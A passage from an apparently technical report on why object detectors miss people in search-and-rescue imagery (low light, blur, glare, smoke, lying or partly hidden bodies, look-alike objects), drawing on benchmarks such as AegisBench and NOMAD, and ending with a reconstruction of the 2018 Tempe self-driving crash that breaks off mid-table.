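### Darkness, blur, glare and muddy water

Photons arrive at random, so a pixel that collects *N* of them on average has a count that varies by about √*N* between exposures. In daylight a pixel might collect 10,000 photons and vary by 100. A coat 10 per cent brighter than the ground then differs from it by 1,000 photons, or ten times the noise. Each stop of lost light halves the count. After 4.5 stops the pixel collects about 450 photons and varies by 21, and the coat differs from the ground by only 45, about twice the noise. The camera's electronics also add read noise, which doesn't depend on the light level and so matters most in the dark. Amplifying the signal brightens the picture but doesn't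 make the coat stand out more from the noise.

A camera can also keep its shutter open for longer, at the price of motion blur:

blur in pixels = speed × exposure time / ground sampling distance

If a camera flies at 10 metres per second and each pixel covers 4 centimetres of ground, an exposure of 1/1000 of a second blurs the image by a quarter of a pixel. An exposure of 1/25 of a second blurs it by 10 pixels, nearly the 12-pixel width of a person lying down. During the longer exposure, a gust that turns the camera at 10 degrees per second adds another 17 pixels of blur from a height of 100 metres, unless the camera mount cancels the movement.

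*Event-based object detection under adverse lighting and motion* (Feng and Zhou, 2026) measured how darkness and speed together affect detection in real driving footage. In low light, their colour-camera detector found 43 per cent of the medium-sized objects that hardly moved across the image, and 19 per cent of those that moved more than 20 pixels per frame.

In rain, nearby drops appear as streaks because they move during the exposure, distant drops merge into a haze like thin fog, and drops on the lens blur the same patch of every picture.

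Glare hides objects by saturating the camera's pixels. A pixel can hold only so much charge, and once full it records white however much more light reaches it. Two surfaces that both saturate their pixels look identical, and no later processing can separate them. On water, every ripple at the right angle reflects the sun into the lens. Automatic exposure takes a moment to adapt, so a ground robot's images can also saturate when it drives out of a dark building. At the worst moment in Feng and Zhou's simulation of a vehicle leaving a tunnel, 35 per cent of the pixels were saturated and the colour detector found none of the three vehicles in view.

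Muddy water scatters and absorbs light so strongly that a camera records little below the surface. An image of a person standing in a flood may show only the head and shoulders, which cover far fewer pixels than a whole body would.

### AegisBench: nine conditions and three detectors

The most direct measurement of how these conditions affect finding people from drones is in *AegisBench*, a preprint by two school students. Vinaykumar and Kamasani (2026) applied nine kinds of simulated damage, each at three severities, to real photographs from two public collections. The HERIDAL test images are 101 high-altitude photographs of wilderness, each 4,000 by 3,000 pixels, with 337 people in them. The SARD test images are 862 frames of drone video, each 640 by 640 pixels, in which actors play 1,097 injured or lost people.

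The experiment used three detectors of different design, all trained on clear images only. Faster R-CNN first proposes regions and then classifies each one. YOLOv11 does both in a single pass. RT-DETR is a transformer, a type of network that relates distant parts of an image to one another. Each detector kept the same confidence threshold throughout, the one that best balanced recall and precision on clear images. A search team can't tune the threshold to the day's smoke either, because it has no labelled images of it.

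The table gives the range of recall across the three detectors at the worst severity.

| Condition | Worst simulated setting | Recall, HERIDAL | Recall, SARD |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clear | None | 0.745–0.792 | 0.879–0.891 |
| Glare on water | 19% of pixels saturated | 0.614–0.682 | 0.629–0.666 |
| Standing water | Murky layer over 39% of the image | 0.326–0.472 | 0.459–0.495 |
| Muddy tint | Brown cast, low contrast | 0.024–0.163 | 0.074–0.191 |
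| Smoke | Optical depth 1.39 | 0.148–0.407 | 0.303–0.391 |
| Firelight | Orange cast, light haze | 0.086–0.401 | 0.099–0.407 |
| Dust | Optical depth 1.43 | 0.071–0.104 | 0.050–0.160 |
| Rain | 800 streaks per million pixels | 0.003–0.056 | 0.778–0.855 |
| Motion blur | 100 pixels (HERIDAL), 16 pixels (SARD) | 0.000–0.003 | 0.329–0.478 |
| Low light | 4.5% of the light | 0.000 | 0.000 |

Smoke and dust leave almost the same contrast in the picture, but YOLOv11 found 39 per cent of the people in SARD under smoke and 6 per cent under dust. Dust was worse in all 18 comparisons of detector, collection and severity, so a buyer cannot infer performance in dust from a test in smoke. The simulated dust is brown rather than grey, patchier than the smoke, and has coarse grain added. Vinaykumar and Kamasani did not test these differences separately, so the cause is unknown.

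The best detector also changes with the condition, which an average over all conditions would hide. Under firelight, Faster R-CNN kept a recall of about 0.40 on both collections, while the other two detectors fell to between 0.09 and 0.15. Under smoke on HERIDAL, Faster R-CNN had the lowest recall of the three, at 0.148, compared with 0.407 for YOLOv11.

The simulation produces much of the gap in the rain and blur figures, where high-altitude photographs suffer far more than low ones, because the software scales the length of streaks and blur to the width of the image. At the worst severity, a rain streak is about 120 pixels long on HERIDAL and 19 on SARD, although most people in both collections measure between 32 and 96 pixels. The HERIDAL people therefore received about six times as much blur for their size. The example camera, at a height of 100 metres and moving at 10 metres per second,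 would need an exposure of 0.4 seconds to produce a 100-pixel smear, which no survey pilot would choose. The SARD figures for rain and blur are more plausible.

The muddy tint is also harsher than a real flood for people above the surface, because the software colours the whole photograph, including the person. In a real flood, a man standing chest-deep in brown water keeps the colour and contrast of his face and shirt.

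The severity levels do not correspond to particular disasters, and Vinaykumar and Kamasani applied the conditions one at a time. A flood at night would combine darkness, rain, blur and muddy water, and the separate figures do not predict how well a detector would perform under all four together.

### How solid is the zero in low light?

A badly placed threshold could explain why three detectors had zero recall on two collections. The detectors might be putting boxes on people, but with scores too low to be reported. Average precision tests for this. The evaluator lowers the threshold step by step, notes the precision at each level of recall, and averages it over all levels from 0 to 1. Precision counts as zero at levels the detector never reaches, so average precision cannot exceed the detector's highest recall at any threshold.

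At the worst low-light setting, no detector scored above 0.010 on either collection. Vinaykumar and Kamasani conclude that the detections are absent. A score near zero could also mean that there are a few correct boxes among many false ones, but a reviewer could not use those either. In either case, changing the threshold would not have made the search succeed.

The same comparison is more hopeful for muddy water, where YOLOv11 had a recall of 0.191 and an average precision of 0.408 on SARD. At some lower threshold it must therefore find at least about 40 per cent of the people, though with more false alarms.

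Chance in training was another possible explanation, because networks that start from different random numbers end up slightly different. Vinaykumar and Kamasani trained YOLOv11 three times on SARD. Recall ranged from 0.874 to 0.891 on clear images and from 0.184 to 0.234 at the mildest low-light setting. At the worst setting, none of the three versions found any of the 1,097 people, so the true recall in these images must be very low, though not necessarily zero.

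It is more doubtful that a real camera would produce such images. On a scale where a white surface in full light has a brightness of 1, the worst setting reduces that surface to 0.045 and adds read noise with a standard deviation of 0.028, so even a white coat is only 1.6 times as bright as the typical noise. Feng and Zhou also darkened photographs by computer, but they simulated a camera with read noise of 5 electrons in a pixel that holds 10,000. That is 0.0005 on the same scale, less than a fiftieth as much noise. Their simulated camera also amplified the signal by up to 16 times, as real cameras do.

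With those settings, their colour detector kept 87 per cent of its average precision after losing up to 3 stops of light, 36 per cent after 6 and 18 per cent after 7. The test was easier in other ways, because the detector had trained on night driving and most of the objects were vehicles. Still, the result suggests that heavy simulated noise, as well as darkness, caused the AegisBench score to fall to exactly zero at 4.5 stops. Vinaykumar and Kamasani themselves list separating the effects of brightness, noise and colour shift as an open question.

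In the same preprint, the YOLOv11 trained on SARD found 2 of the 759 people in 300 real drone images taken at dusk or at night, from the public VisDrone collection. The simulator therefore cannot be the only reason for poor results at night, but the test does not show how much darkness contributed. The VisDrone images show lit city streets, and the pedestrians differ in size and setting from the actors in SARD. The detector might have missed many of them in daylight too, and the preprint has no daytime test on comparable scenes.

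A proper test of the effect of darkness would compare photographs of the same place by day and by night. *DarkDriving* (2026) provides such pairs for road scenes, aligned to within centimetres. For drones, *AeroLLE* (2026) offers 1,200 real night images, but software generated their daylight counterparts, so the pairs cannot show what a detector would have found in the real scene by day.

### People in real night footage

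Feng and Zhou's tests on driving footage from PEOD, an existing collection, showed a less complete failure in the dark than AegisBench did, mainly because their colour detector had been trained on 59,628 frames of the same kind of road, many of them dark. In low-light frames, defined as those with at least 95 per cent of pixels close to black, the detector found 38 per cent of the people, compared with 47 per cent in well-lit frames. The scenes differ between the two groups, so the gap does not measure the effect of darkness alone.

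The colour detector did much worse on small figures, finding 3 per cent of the people in low light who covered less than 32 by 32 pixels. The example person from 100 metres up, at 42 by 12 pixels, covers half that area, so a drone search at night is closer to this case than to the overall one. Every detector in the comparison was weakest on small people, so darkness is not the only cause.

Feng and Zhou could count people whom the colour camera barely recorded because PEOD also filmed each scene with an event camera through the same optical path. An event camera reports changes in brightness at each pixel instead of taking pictures at fixed intervals. For dark scenes, annotators drew the boxes on images reconstructed from the event camera's data. A detector using the event camera found 69 per cent of all the people in low light and 30 per cent of the small ones, so there was still enough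 light to reveal many of the people the colour system missed. However, event cameras depend on movement in the image, and nobody in this comparison tested one on a motionless casualty seen from a drone.

### Misses without a trace, and glare

To examine how detections fail, Vinaykumar and Kamasani also measured the overlap between a detector's boxes for each person it found in both the clear and the damaged version of an image, from 0 for none to 1 for identical boxes. On SARD, YOLOv11's boxes stayed close to their original positions until it stopped detecting the people. Its recall fell from 0.89 to zero across the conditions, while the average overlap never fell below 0.78. In low light, the number of people found in both versions fell from 202 at the mildest severity to 8 and then to none. Strong blur on HERIDAL was an exception, with an average overlap of 0.62 among the 34 people YOLOv11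 still found at the mildest setting.

Detectors miss people in low-contrast images because the early layers of the network respond more weakly to the edges of a body, which lowers the score for that region. If the score falls below the threshold, the software deletes the box around the person. An ordinary detector has no separate output for an image too dark or smoky to search, so it returns the same empty list for a black frame as for a clear image of an empty hillside.

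A reviewer who opens only marked frames never sees the dark ones, where the detector has drawn no boxes. Adding a second reviewer does not help, because both work from the same empty list. A box drawn beside a person would at least lead a reviewer to the right frame. Vinaykumar and Kamasani point out that missing boxes defeat human oversight that relies on noticing mistakes. They recommend checking the light during the flight, which a drone can do with few resources.

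The error then carries over into the search map. If the team uses YOLOv11's clear-weather recall of 0.891 as the flight's probability of detection, a search that finds no one lowers the probability that the person is in the area from 0.40 to 0.07. If the flight took place in light where recall was zero, that probability should have stayed at 0.40.

At the worst severity of simulated glare on SARD, Faster R-CNN's false alarms rose from 33 to 655, and its precision fell from 0.967 to 0.513. The simulated glints are small, bright patches with sharp edges. The training images contained none, so the network had no chance to learn that they are not people. At ten seconds each, the 655 false alarms would take a reviewer almost two hours to dismiss, compared with under six minutes for the 33 on clear images.

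An operator will notice so many boxes and can turn the drone away from the sun or fly at another hour. But recall also fell, from 0.879 to 0.629, so the detector missed more people even as it drew more boxes. As in the dark, nothing on the screen alerts the operator to these misses.

### Training on darkened images

If detectors fail in the dark because they were trained only on daylight images, training them on dark images should help. Vinaykumar and Kamasani further trained the three SARD-trained detectors on every original image plus one darkened copy of it. They darkened the copies to the mild or middle severity and kept the worst severity for testing.

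| Detector | Recall at worst low light, before | After | Average change in recall, 24 other damaged conditions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Faster R-CNN | 0.000 | 0.121 | +0.037 |
| RT-DETR | 0.000 | 0.059 | −0.043 |
| YOLOv11 | 0.000 | 0.188 | −0.019 |

All three now found some people at a level of darkness they had not trained on, which shows that the worst images still contained usable information. Part of the original failure therefore came from the training set, but even the best of the three still missed four people in five.

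Retraining for the night affected performance in other conditions differently for each design. Faster R-CNN improved on average in those conditions, and none of its other results fell by more than 0.03. RT-DETR lost more than 0.03 in 17 of the 24 other conditions and 0.03 on clear images. YOLOv11 lost more than 0.03 in 8 of the 24. A team that retrains a detector for the night therefore needs to retest it in daylight.

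The retrained YOLOv11 found 4 of the 759 people in the 300 real night images, up from 2 before retraining. One plausible reason for the small gain is that the network had adapted to the simulator's particular noise and tint. Another is that the city scenes were unfamiliar, which retraining on darkened SARD pictures could not fix.

Feng and Zhou got a larger gain by training on real night footage. Training the colour detector on the PEOD driving images raised its average precision in low light from 9.0 to 21.3, on a stricter version of the 0-to-100 score, and hardly changed the result in well-lit frames. In overexposed frames, however, the score fell from 37.8 to 23.8, possibly because the training footage contained few such frames. The test roads resembled the training roads, so the gain would probably be smaller somewhere new.

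### Tests in real fog and smoke

Simulated haze has the same weakness as simulated darkness. For *HazyDet*, Feng, Chen and colleagues (2024) photographed 600 scenes from drones in real fog and added haze to clear photographs using the equation given above. Faster R-CNN, trained only on clear images, scored 39.5 out of 100 on the simulated haze and 21.5 on the real fog. The two sets show different scenes, so fog cannot account for the entire gap, but a buyer who saw only the simulated score would expect nearly twice the performance measured in real fog. The objects were cars, trucks and buses. People are smaller, and these results give no reason to think they would be easier to find.

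The researchers then cleaned the pictures with nine haze-removal programs before running the detector. The best program added 5.3 points on simulated haze and 2.7 on real fog. Three of the nine made detection worse on real fog, so a picture that looks clearer to a person is not necessarily easier for a detector.

Training on hazy images worked better. A Faster R-CNN trained first on simulated haze and then on 400 real fog photographs scored 33.4 on the real test images. The same two-stage training raised another detector's score on real fog from 25.6 to 35.6. That detector's score on simulated haze stayed at 49.5, so testing only on simulated images would not have shown the improvement.

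Fire smoke is less even than fog. Narayanan, Hu and colleagues (2022), in *A Multi-purpose Realistic Haze Benchmark with Quantifiable Haze Levels and Ground Truth*, criticise simulated haze for assuming that the particles are spread uniformly. AegisBench varies its haze across the picture, but the pattern is still artificial. Narayanan and colleagues released real smoke from military generators over vehicles, mannequins and barriers, and filmed it from a drone and a ground robot while lasers measured the transmission. It ranged from 100 per cent to below 1 per cent (an optical depth of more than 4.6). The worst smoke in AegisBench still transmits 25 per cent of the light, so recall in a real fire could be lower than the 0.148 to 0.407 recorded in that smoke.

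Tests of this kind remain rare because the conditions are hard to film and even harder to label. *FlyAwareV2* (2025) added the weather to clear images by computer because flying in heavy rain or dense fog was impractical. *SmokeSeer* (2025) used real drone footage made with a county fire department, but gives no accuracy figures for it because nobody could establish what the scene looked like without the smoke. *Local Variance-Guided Adaptive Infrared–Thermal Sensor Fusion Framework for Human Target Detection* uses images of people in dense smoke at a firefighting simulation. An industrial partner supplied the images under a confidentiality agreement.

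Field teams report the problem but don't measure it. One team in the DARPA Triage Challenge, a US government competition for robots that assess casualties, wrote in *Multimodal Bayesian Network for Robust Assessment of Casualties in Autonomous Triage* (2025) that its field experiments showed the importance of testing in smoke, dust and debris. There is even less evidence about snow, since AegisBench has no snow condition and the snow images released with SARD are also simulated.

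## People and objects that look unlike the training examples

Even in a sharp, well-lit photograph, a detector can miss a person who is lying down, half buried or coated in mud, because few of the people in its training images looked like that. It can also mark a boulder as a person if the boulder looks more like the people in those images than an injured hiker does.

### How a detector comes to expect upright, clean, whole people

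Training strengthens a network's response to any feature that separates people from the background. Suppose 95 of every 100 people in the training images are upright. A network that responds mainly to tall, narrow outlines will find nearly all of those 95, so training can correct it only through the other five. Test images usually come from the same collection, so the network scores about 95 per cent on them too, and the test does not reveal the weakness.

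Clean clothing, visible legs and a nearby path can become cues in the same way if most people in the training images have them. The next table uses an invented detector that starts each region's total at −3. It adds 2 for an upright outline, 1.5 for clean, bright clothing, 1.5 for visible legs and 1 for a path. It then converts the total, *s*, to a score between 0 and 1 with the formula 1/(1 + e<sup>−*s*</sup>), which many real detectors also use.

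| Invented example | Total | Score |
|---|---|---|
| Walking on a path in a bright jacket | 3 | 0.95 |
| Lying away from the path in the same jacket | 0 | 0.50 |
| Also covered in mud | −1.5 | 0.18 |
| Also buried from the waist down | −3 | 0.05 |

Real networks combine far more features than this, in ways nobody wrote down, but they can fail in the same way. A person who lacks one cue may still score above the threshold, but someone who lacks several, as accident victims often do, scores far below it.

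The background can influence a network's answer more than the object does. *PeRFception* (2022) describes a test of a network trained on CO3D, a collection of pictures of everyday objects. Software highlighted the parts of each picture that most influenced the network's answer, and in many outdoor scenes those parts were in the background. Swapping the background in half of the training pictures improved accuracy, but swapping it in all of them did not.

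### Lying and twisted bodies

Kramer, Wachenfeld and von Stryk (2026), in *TriSAR-3D and PaintFusion*, measured the effect of posture by removing every lying person from a training set. They had recorded people standing, walking, sitting and lying, indoors and outdoors, by day and by night, with a lidar, a colour camera and a thermal camera. They trained each of ten detectors twice, with and without the lying people, and tested both versions on the same frames. All ten used lidar, and six added one or both cameras. The table gives average precision out of 100 for four of them, first with the full training set and then without lying people.

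| Detector | Sensors | Everyone | Walking | Lying |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CenterPoint | Lidar | 53.4 → 49.4 | 62.5 → 62.6 | 23.8 → 0.1 |
| BEVFusion | Lidar, colour | 60.5 → 54.8 | 62.6 → 71.0 | 22.3 → 0.2 |
| Thermal PointPainting | Lidar, thermal | 52.2 → 39.7 | 62.3 → 56.5 | 2.9 → 0.0 |
| PaintFusion | Lidar, colour, thermal | 65.4 → 62.4 | 68.0 → 69.3 | 18.4 → 0.2 |

Detectors that had not been trained on people lying down all scored 0.3 or lower on them. PaintFusion's score for all people combined fell by only 3 points, so a buyer who saw only that figure would have no reason to suspect a problem.

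The detectors may have detected some of the people lying down despite scoring near zero. The test counts a three-dimensional box as correct only if the volume it shares with the hand-checked box is at least half of their combined volume. If a detector draws an upright box, 0.6 metres square and 1.8 metres tall, over someone whose true box is 1.8 metres long, 0.6 wide and 0.4 high, the overlap is about 15 per cent. The test would reject the detector's box, even though that box would lead a rescuer to the right spot.

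Even with the full training set, lying down was the hardest posture for eight of the ten detectors. The conditions were also fairly easy, because the sensors did not move, everyone was within 30 metres, and there was no smoke or dust. The test clips came from the same recordings as the training clips, so a robot in an unfamiliar building would probably do worse.

*Casualty Detection from 3D Point Cloud Data* (2018) describes an earlier attempt to solve this problem for ground robots, using a human dummy in sixteen combinations of position and camera angle. Standard person-finding software did not work on these scenes until the researchers added them to its training data. Their own method flattened the depth measurements onto the floor, so that a lying body showed its full length, and compared the resulting outline with a template. The near-perfect result they report covers only those sixteen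 scenes, and a real casualty may be curled up or pinned in a position that no template matches.

Smaller differences in posture also affect detection. In *Beyond Overall Accuracy*, Khoshkdahan, Akbari and colleagues (2025) ran eight detectors on street photographs of 194,909 pedestrians in 31 European cities. The detectors missed people more often when their legs were straight and close together than when they were in mid-stride, perhaps because a person with closed legs looks more like a post. They also missed people more often from the side than from the front.

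### When only part of the body is visible

Russell Bernal, Scheirer and Cleland-Huang (2023) built *NOMAD*, a collection of aerial images, to measure how detection changes as less of a person is visible. They used a drone to film 100 adult actors at 12 sites, including a forest park, a quarry, farms and a lake shore. Most actors walked, lay down and hid behind an obstacle, while others acted out drowning. Each actor repeated the routine with the drone at five distances, from 10 to 90 metres.

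Annotators drew a box around the actor in 42,825 frames and estimated how much of the body was visible. Each body part counted for a fixed percentage, or half that percentage if less than half the part was visible. The total placed the person in one of ten visibility levels. The lowest level covers anything up to 10 per cent of the body, which could be a single hand.

The distances given in NOMAD are shorter than the true line of sight. At "90 metres", the drone was 90 metres up and 90 metres to the side, so it was about 127 metres from the actor. Each pixel then covered 3.8 centimetres, almost the same as with the example survey camera at 100 metres. But the NOMAD camera pointed down at roughly 45 degrees, while a survey camera points straight down, so detectors could perform differently on survey photographs.

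The researchers first tested three detectors trained on ordinary photographs, mostly taken at ground level. All three did reasonably well on fully visible people at the closest distance. Their average precision fell sharply as the drone moved away, and as an obstacle hid more of the body, even at the closest distance.

Training on aerial images did not remove the problem. In *Psych-Occlusion*, Russell Bernal, Cleland-Huang and Scheirer (2024) trained RetinaNet, one of the three detectors, on images of 80 of the actors and tested it on images of ten others. They judged its performance inadequate when less than half of the body was visible and the drone was beyond the 10-metre position. They had split the collection by actor rather than location, and 100 actors shared 12 sites, so the detector had probably seen the test scenery during training and could do worse at a location it had not seen.

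People also struggle with these images. In the same study, online workers searched 4,883 NOMAD frames with an on-screen magnifying glass, and they were less accurate when the person was farther away or more of the body was hidden. From the 30-metre position, they needed about 18 seconds to search 2,500 square metres, while a detector can process such an image in under a tenth of a second. At 18 seconds per frame, reviewing all the images from the Wu-Murad search would take 94 hours instead of 52. The workers also knew that every picture contained a person. A reviewer on a real search can't assume this and may give up sooner.

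Street images give a clearer idea of the size of the effect. *Occlusion for Free* (2026) reports that a detector tested on the KITTI driving dataset missed 27 per cent of largely hidden pedestrians and 3 per cent of fully visible ones. The hidden pedestrians were also further away on average (16.9 metres compared with 13.2), so distance may explain part of the gap. The paper also describes a way to recognise a partly hidden person by comparing two estimates of their distance, both made using a single camera. Given one heavily hidden pedestrian and one visible one, the method correctly identifies the more hidden one about 91 per cent of the time. But it only works on people the detector has already found, so it cannot warn a robot about those the detector missed.

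Detection also depends on which part of the body is hidden. At a confidence threshold of 0.5, ALFNet, one of the eight detectors that Khoshkdahan and colleagues tested, missed pedestrians with a hidden left ankle 31.7 percentage points more often than those whose ankle was visible. A hidden nose made a difference of only about 4 points. For Cascade R-CNN, the most accurate of the eight, the ankle difference was 8.8 points. The ankle is seldom hidden alone, since a parked car usually covers most of the leg too. The result is still discouraging for searches of floods and collapsed buildings, where water and rubble often cover the legs first.

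Only a swimmer's head may be visible above the water. In the NOMAD dataset, a face covers about 1,981 pixels from the closest camera position and 24 from the furthest. At 4 by 6 pixels, a head without visible shoulders or limbs could be mistaken for a buoy or a seabird. The published scores combine the water scenes with all the others, so they do not measure how often a detector finds a head above water.

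### Mud, viewpoint and children

Mud can make a person hard to see without covering any of their outline. A red jacket on a grassy riverbank contrasts strongly with the ground around it. Once clay from the bank coats the jacket, that contrast fades, and neither good light nor flying lower restores it. AegisBench does not test this case, because its muddy tint also coloured the ground. The nearest field evidence is in *Aerial Person Detection under Edge Constraints*, where two detectors rarely picked out a still person in earth-coloured clothes.

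Seen from directly overhead, a standing person appears as a head and shoulders, with the legs mostly hidden. Few people take photographs from that angle, so general image collections contain few such views. *Objaverse* (2022) gives the example of a television, which hardly anyone photographs from behind. The paper tested networks on three-dimensional models of objects, each rendered from 12 random directions. Networks that could recognise an object from at least one direction often failed from the others.

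Children are smaller than adults and have different proportions. At 4 centimetres per pixel, a child 1.1 metres tall lying on the ground is about 27 pixels long, compared with 42 for the adult in the earlier example. Khoshkdahan and colleagues cite earlier street research in which detectors missed children about 1.3 to 1.4 times as often as adults. The actors in NOMAD were all between 18 and 78, so its results cannot be used to measure this gap from the air. A team that expects to search for children should ask a supplier for separate figures on detecting them.

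### Rocks, animals, litter and manikins

A hillside may have 10,000 rocks and bushes about the size of a person. If a detector wrongly marks one in 200 of them as people, it raises 50 false alarms in a search for one hiker. A detector trained on city pedestrians learns to distinguish people from cars and lamp posts, but its training images contain few boulders. This could explain why many rocks and branches were marked in the Wu-Murad search.

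These look-alikes make it harder to find people who score low. If the threshold were low enough to report the muddy casualty in the invented example, the detector would also report every rock and tree stump that scores above 0.18. Adding photographs of local rocks, labelled as background, to the training set can reduce the false alarms. But too many rocks that resemble a crouching person could cause the network to miss crouching people, so a team should measure recall again after retraining.

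A thermal camera can distinguish a cold log from a person, but sun-warmed stones still cause false alarms, as do sheep and deer, which may be about the size of a curled-up person.

Litter is harder to classify, because a discarded jacket may belong to the missing person. A test that counts only people will record a detection of that jacket as a false alarm, so the buyer and supplier need to agree in advance which objects count as clues.

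An object detector could mark each display manikin in a collapsed shop as a person because of its human shape. A thermal camera would usually show that the manikins are cold, but a dead or severely chilled person may look the same, so coldness alone is not enough reason to dismiss a figure.

### Rotated objects and other tests of general recognition

Researchers studied the same weakness with everyday objects before most of these rescue collections existed. They mainly tested image classifiers, which give one label to a whole picture instead of drawing boxes. The classifiers had been trained on ImageNet, a collection of about 1.2 million photographs in 1,000 categories.

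Alcorn, Li and colleagues (2018), in *Strike (with) a Pose*, tested how well the Inception-v3 classifier recognised familiar objects in unfamiliar positions. They used computer models of 30 objects found around roads, such as a school bus, a fire engine and a traffic light. In ordinary views, the classifier labelled 83 per cent of the pictures correctly. When the researchers rotated each object at random and moved it around in front of the camera, the classifier was right in only 3.09 per cent of poses for the median object. Correct answers were more common when the object was close, so small size accounts for some of the failures. But in some poses, turning the object by about 8 degrees was enough to change a correct label into a wrong one.

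Two other ImageNet classifiers also failed on more than 99 per cent of the poses that Inception-v3 had misidentified, and YOLOv3, a detector trained on a different image collection, failed on 75.5 per cent. Adding the difficult poses to the training set did little to improve recognition of new objects of the same kind. A network trained on images of one upside-down fire engine may still fail to recognise another, so photographing a single volunteer in many positions may not be enough to make a network recognise other people in those positions.

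ObjectNet was used to test whether real household photographs cause similar problems. Contributors photographed objects against set backgrounds and at set angles and rotations, so that objects were not tied to their usual surroundings. According to *Complementary datasets to COCO for object detection* (2022), ObjectNet contains 50,000 images in 313 categories, 113 of them shared with ImageNet. Leading classifiers performed about 40 to 45 per cent worse on it than on ImageNet.

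*ObjectNet Dataset* (2020) disputes how much of that drop came from the odd positions. Many of the photographs show several objects, and the original test gave the classifier the whole photograph instead of cropping it to the labelled object. A classifier that named the lamp beside a labelled chair would have been marked wrong. The drop therefore combines the difficulty of recognising the object with that of knowing which object to name.

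Hendrycks, Zhao and colleagues (2019), in *Natural Adversarial Examples*, collected unaltered photographs that a network got wrong. According to *Rethinking Natural Adversarial Examples for Classification Models* (2021), they ran a widely used classifier, ResNet-50, on photographs from the internet and discarded any that it labelled correctly or got wrong with low confidence. After removing pictures of several objects by hand, they had 7,500 images in 200 categories, called ImageNet-A. Another network, DenseNet-121, was right on about 2 per cent of them. The researchers had chosen the images for their difficulty, so this figure does not represent its accuracy on ordinary photographs. The result shows that two different networks make many of the same mistakes, so using a second detector as a check may catch fewer misses than a team would hope.

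### What newer models changed

Vision-language models take a picture and a written question and answer in words. Some do much better with objects in odd positions. In *A comparison between humans and AI at recognizing objects in unusual poses*, Ollikka, Abbas and colleagues (2024) tested people, classifiers and vision-language models on 147 computer-generated images of 51 kinds of object. The images had no background, and each came with two possible names, so guessing would be right 50 per cent of the time.

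| Who or what chose the name | Correct, upright | Correct, rotated |
|---|---|---|
| People, unlimited time | 98.0% | 98.9% |
| People, 40 milliseconds | 90.2% | 69.8% |
| Five image-only classifiers, average | 99.6% | 67.1% |
| Gemini 1.5 Flash | 100% | 97.7% |
| GPT-4o | 100% | 84.8% |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 94.1% | 62.5% |

The classifiers' average on the rotated images is worse than it looks, because a classifier that correctly identified a third of them and guessed the rest would score about 67 per cent. Nearly half of the rotated images were ones that another network had already got wrong, which made the test harder for networks in general. On the other images, the five classifiers averaged only 80 per cent. All five mistook a rotated stretcher for a matchstick, possibly because its legs looked like matchsticks, while most people recognised it even after a brief glance.

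Gemini 1.5 Flash almost matched people who had unlimited time, so networks can overcome their weakness with rotated objects. But models from the same year differed widely, so a buyer cannot assume that every vision-language model has overcome it. These models date from 2024, and newer ones need their own tests. The task was also much easier than a search, because each image contained one large object and the correct name was one of the two choices. The scores do not show whether any of the models would notice a person 42 pixels long in a photograph of 12 million pixels.

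### Unusual forms and unknown classes

A rucksack lying upside down in a stream belongs to a known class but has an unusual appearance if the detector was trained on rucksacks. More varied training photographs may help the detector apply the correct label, which it already has. If the detector was trained only on people, every rucksack belongs to an unknown class. The detector then has no label for rucksacks, and adding photographs of people in more postures will not create one.

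Many classifiers must choose among their known classes, whatever the picture shows. The network computes a raw score *z* for each class and converts these scores into shares that add up to 1. For class *i*, the share is

*p<sub>i</sub>* = e<sup>*z<sub>i</sub>*</sup> / (sum of e<sup>*z<sub>j</sub>*</sup> over all classes *j*)

Suppose the only classes are helmet, rucksack and jacket. A clear photograph of a helmet gets raw scores of 2, −1 and −2, which give helmet a share of 0.94. A round grey stone might get −3, −6 and −7, which means it resembles none of the three. The share for helmet is again 0.94, because the formula depends only on the differences between the scores. The stone gets a confident wrong label because it looks even less like a rucksack or a jacket than like a helmet.

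Hendrycks and colleagues tested this with a second collection, ImageNet-O, of pictures from classes the networks had never trained on. DenseNet-121's confidence separated unknown classes from known ones little better than chance. *Towards Robustness of Neural Networks* (2021) reports that networks reliably give these pictures high-confidence labels from known classes.

Known objects in strange positions can also get confident wrong labels. In tests by Alcorn and colleagues, 30 objects together received 990 of the 1,000 possible labels. Wrong answers with a confidence of at least 0.7 included 797 different labels. The median confidence was 0.41 for correct answers and 0.21 for wrong ones, so a threshold would remove many of the wrong labels, along with a good share of the correct ones.

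Most detectors can also report nothing, so an unknown object may get the nearest known label or no box. *ROD-Dataset* (2026) notes that general-purpose detectors often fail on manhole covers, traffic cones and bicycle racks, which standard collections leave out or show too rarely. Researchers labelled more than 40,000 street obstacles, and six small detectors trained on them each found over 86 per cent of the obstacles in test images from the same collection. Adding a class to the training data can work well for objects that a team can name in advance, such as helmets and rucksacks.

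An open-vocabulary detector accepts class names as text instead of relying on a fixed list, so an operator could type "blue rucksack" during the search without retraining it. The detector can still fail to identify a rucksack that is crushed, muddy or half under water, and the operator must think of the right object to enter.

Anomaly detectors, which mark anything unusual, could find a clue that nobody thought to list, but they can raise many false alarms. *Aerial Person Detection under Edge Constraints* cites a test on colour images from a police search, taken about 300 metres above a forest, in which fewer than 3.5 per cent of such detectors' reports were correct, or more than 27 false alarms for each correct report.

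## Misidentification by cars, factory robots and household robots

A car or robot arm that fails to recognise a person can injure them directly, often within a second or two, whereas a detector that misses a lost hiker delays the rescue.

Cars, factory robots and household robots use an object's label to decide how to move. A driving program brakes for a pedestrian but may drive over a plastic bag. It predicts that a cyclist will follow the lane and that a lamp post will stay where it is. A household robot has to tell a mug from the hand holding it before it closes its gripper. Accidents in Arizona, California and South Korea show that people can be hurt when recognition fails, though usually only when much else goes wrong too.

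### Tempe, 2018: a label that kept changing

On the evening of 18 March 2018, an Uber self-driving test car killed a woman pushing a bicycle across a road in Tempe, Arizona. The US National Transportation Safety Board reconstructed the crash in *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian* (2019). The car's sensors detected her 5.6 seconds before impact and tracked her until the crash, but the software never labelled her a pedestrian.

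| Seconds before impact | Label | Predicted path |
|---|---|---|
| 5.6 | Vehicle | None |
| 5.2 | Other | Standing still |
| 4.2 | Vehicle | Standing still |
| 3.9 | Vehicle | Along the next lane |
| 3.8 to 2.7 | Vehicle and other, alternating | Standing still or along the next lane |
| 2.6 | Bicycle | Standing still |
| 2.5 | Bicycle | Along the next lane |
| 1.5 | Other | Standing still, partly in the car's lane |
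| 1.2 | Bicycle | In the car's lane |

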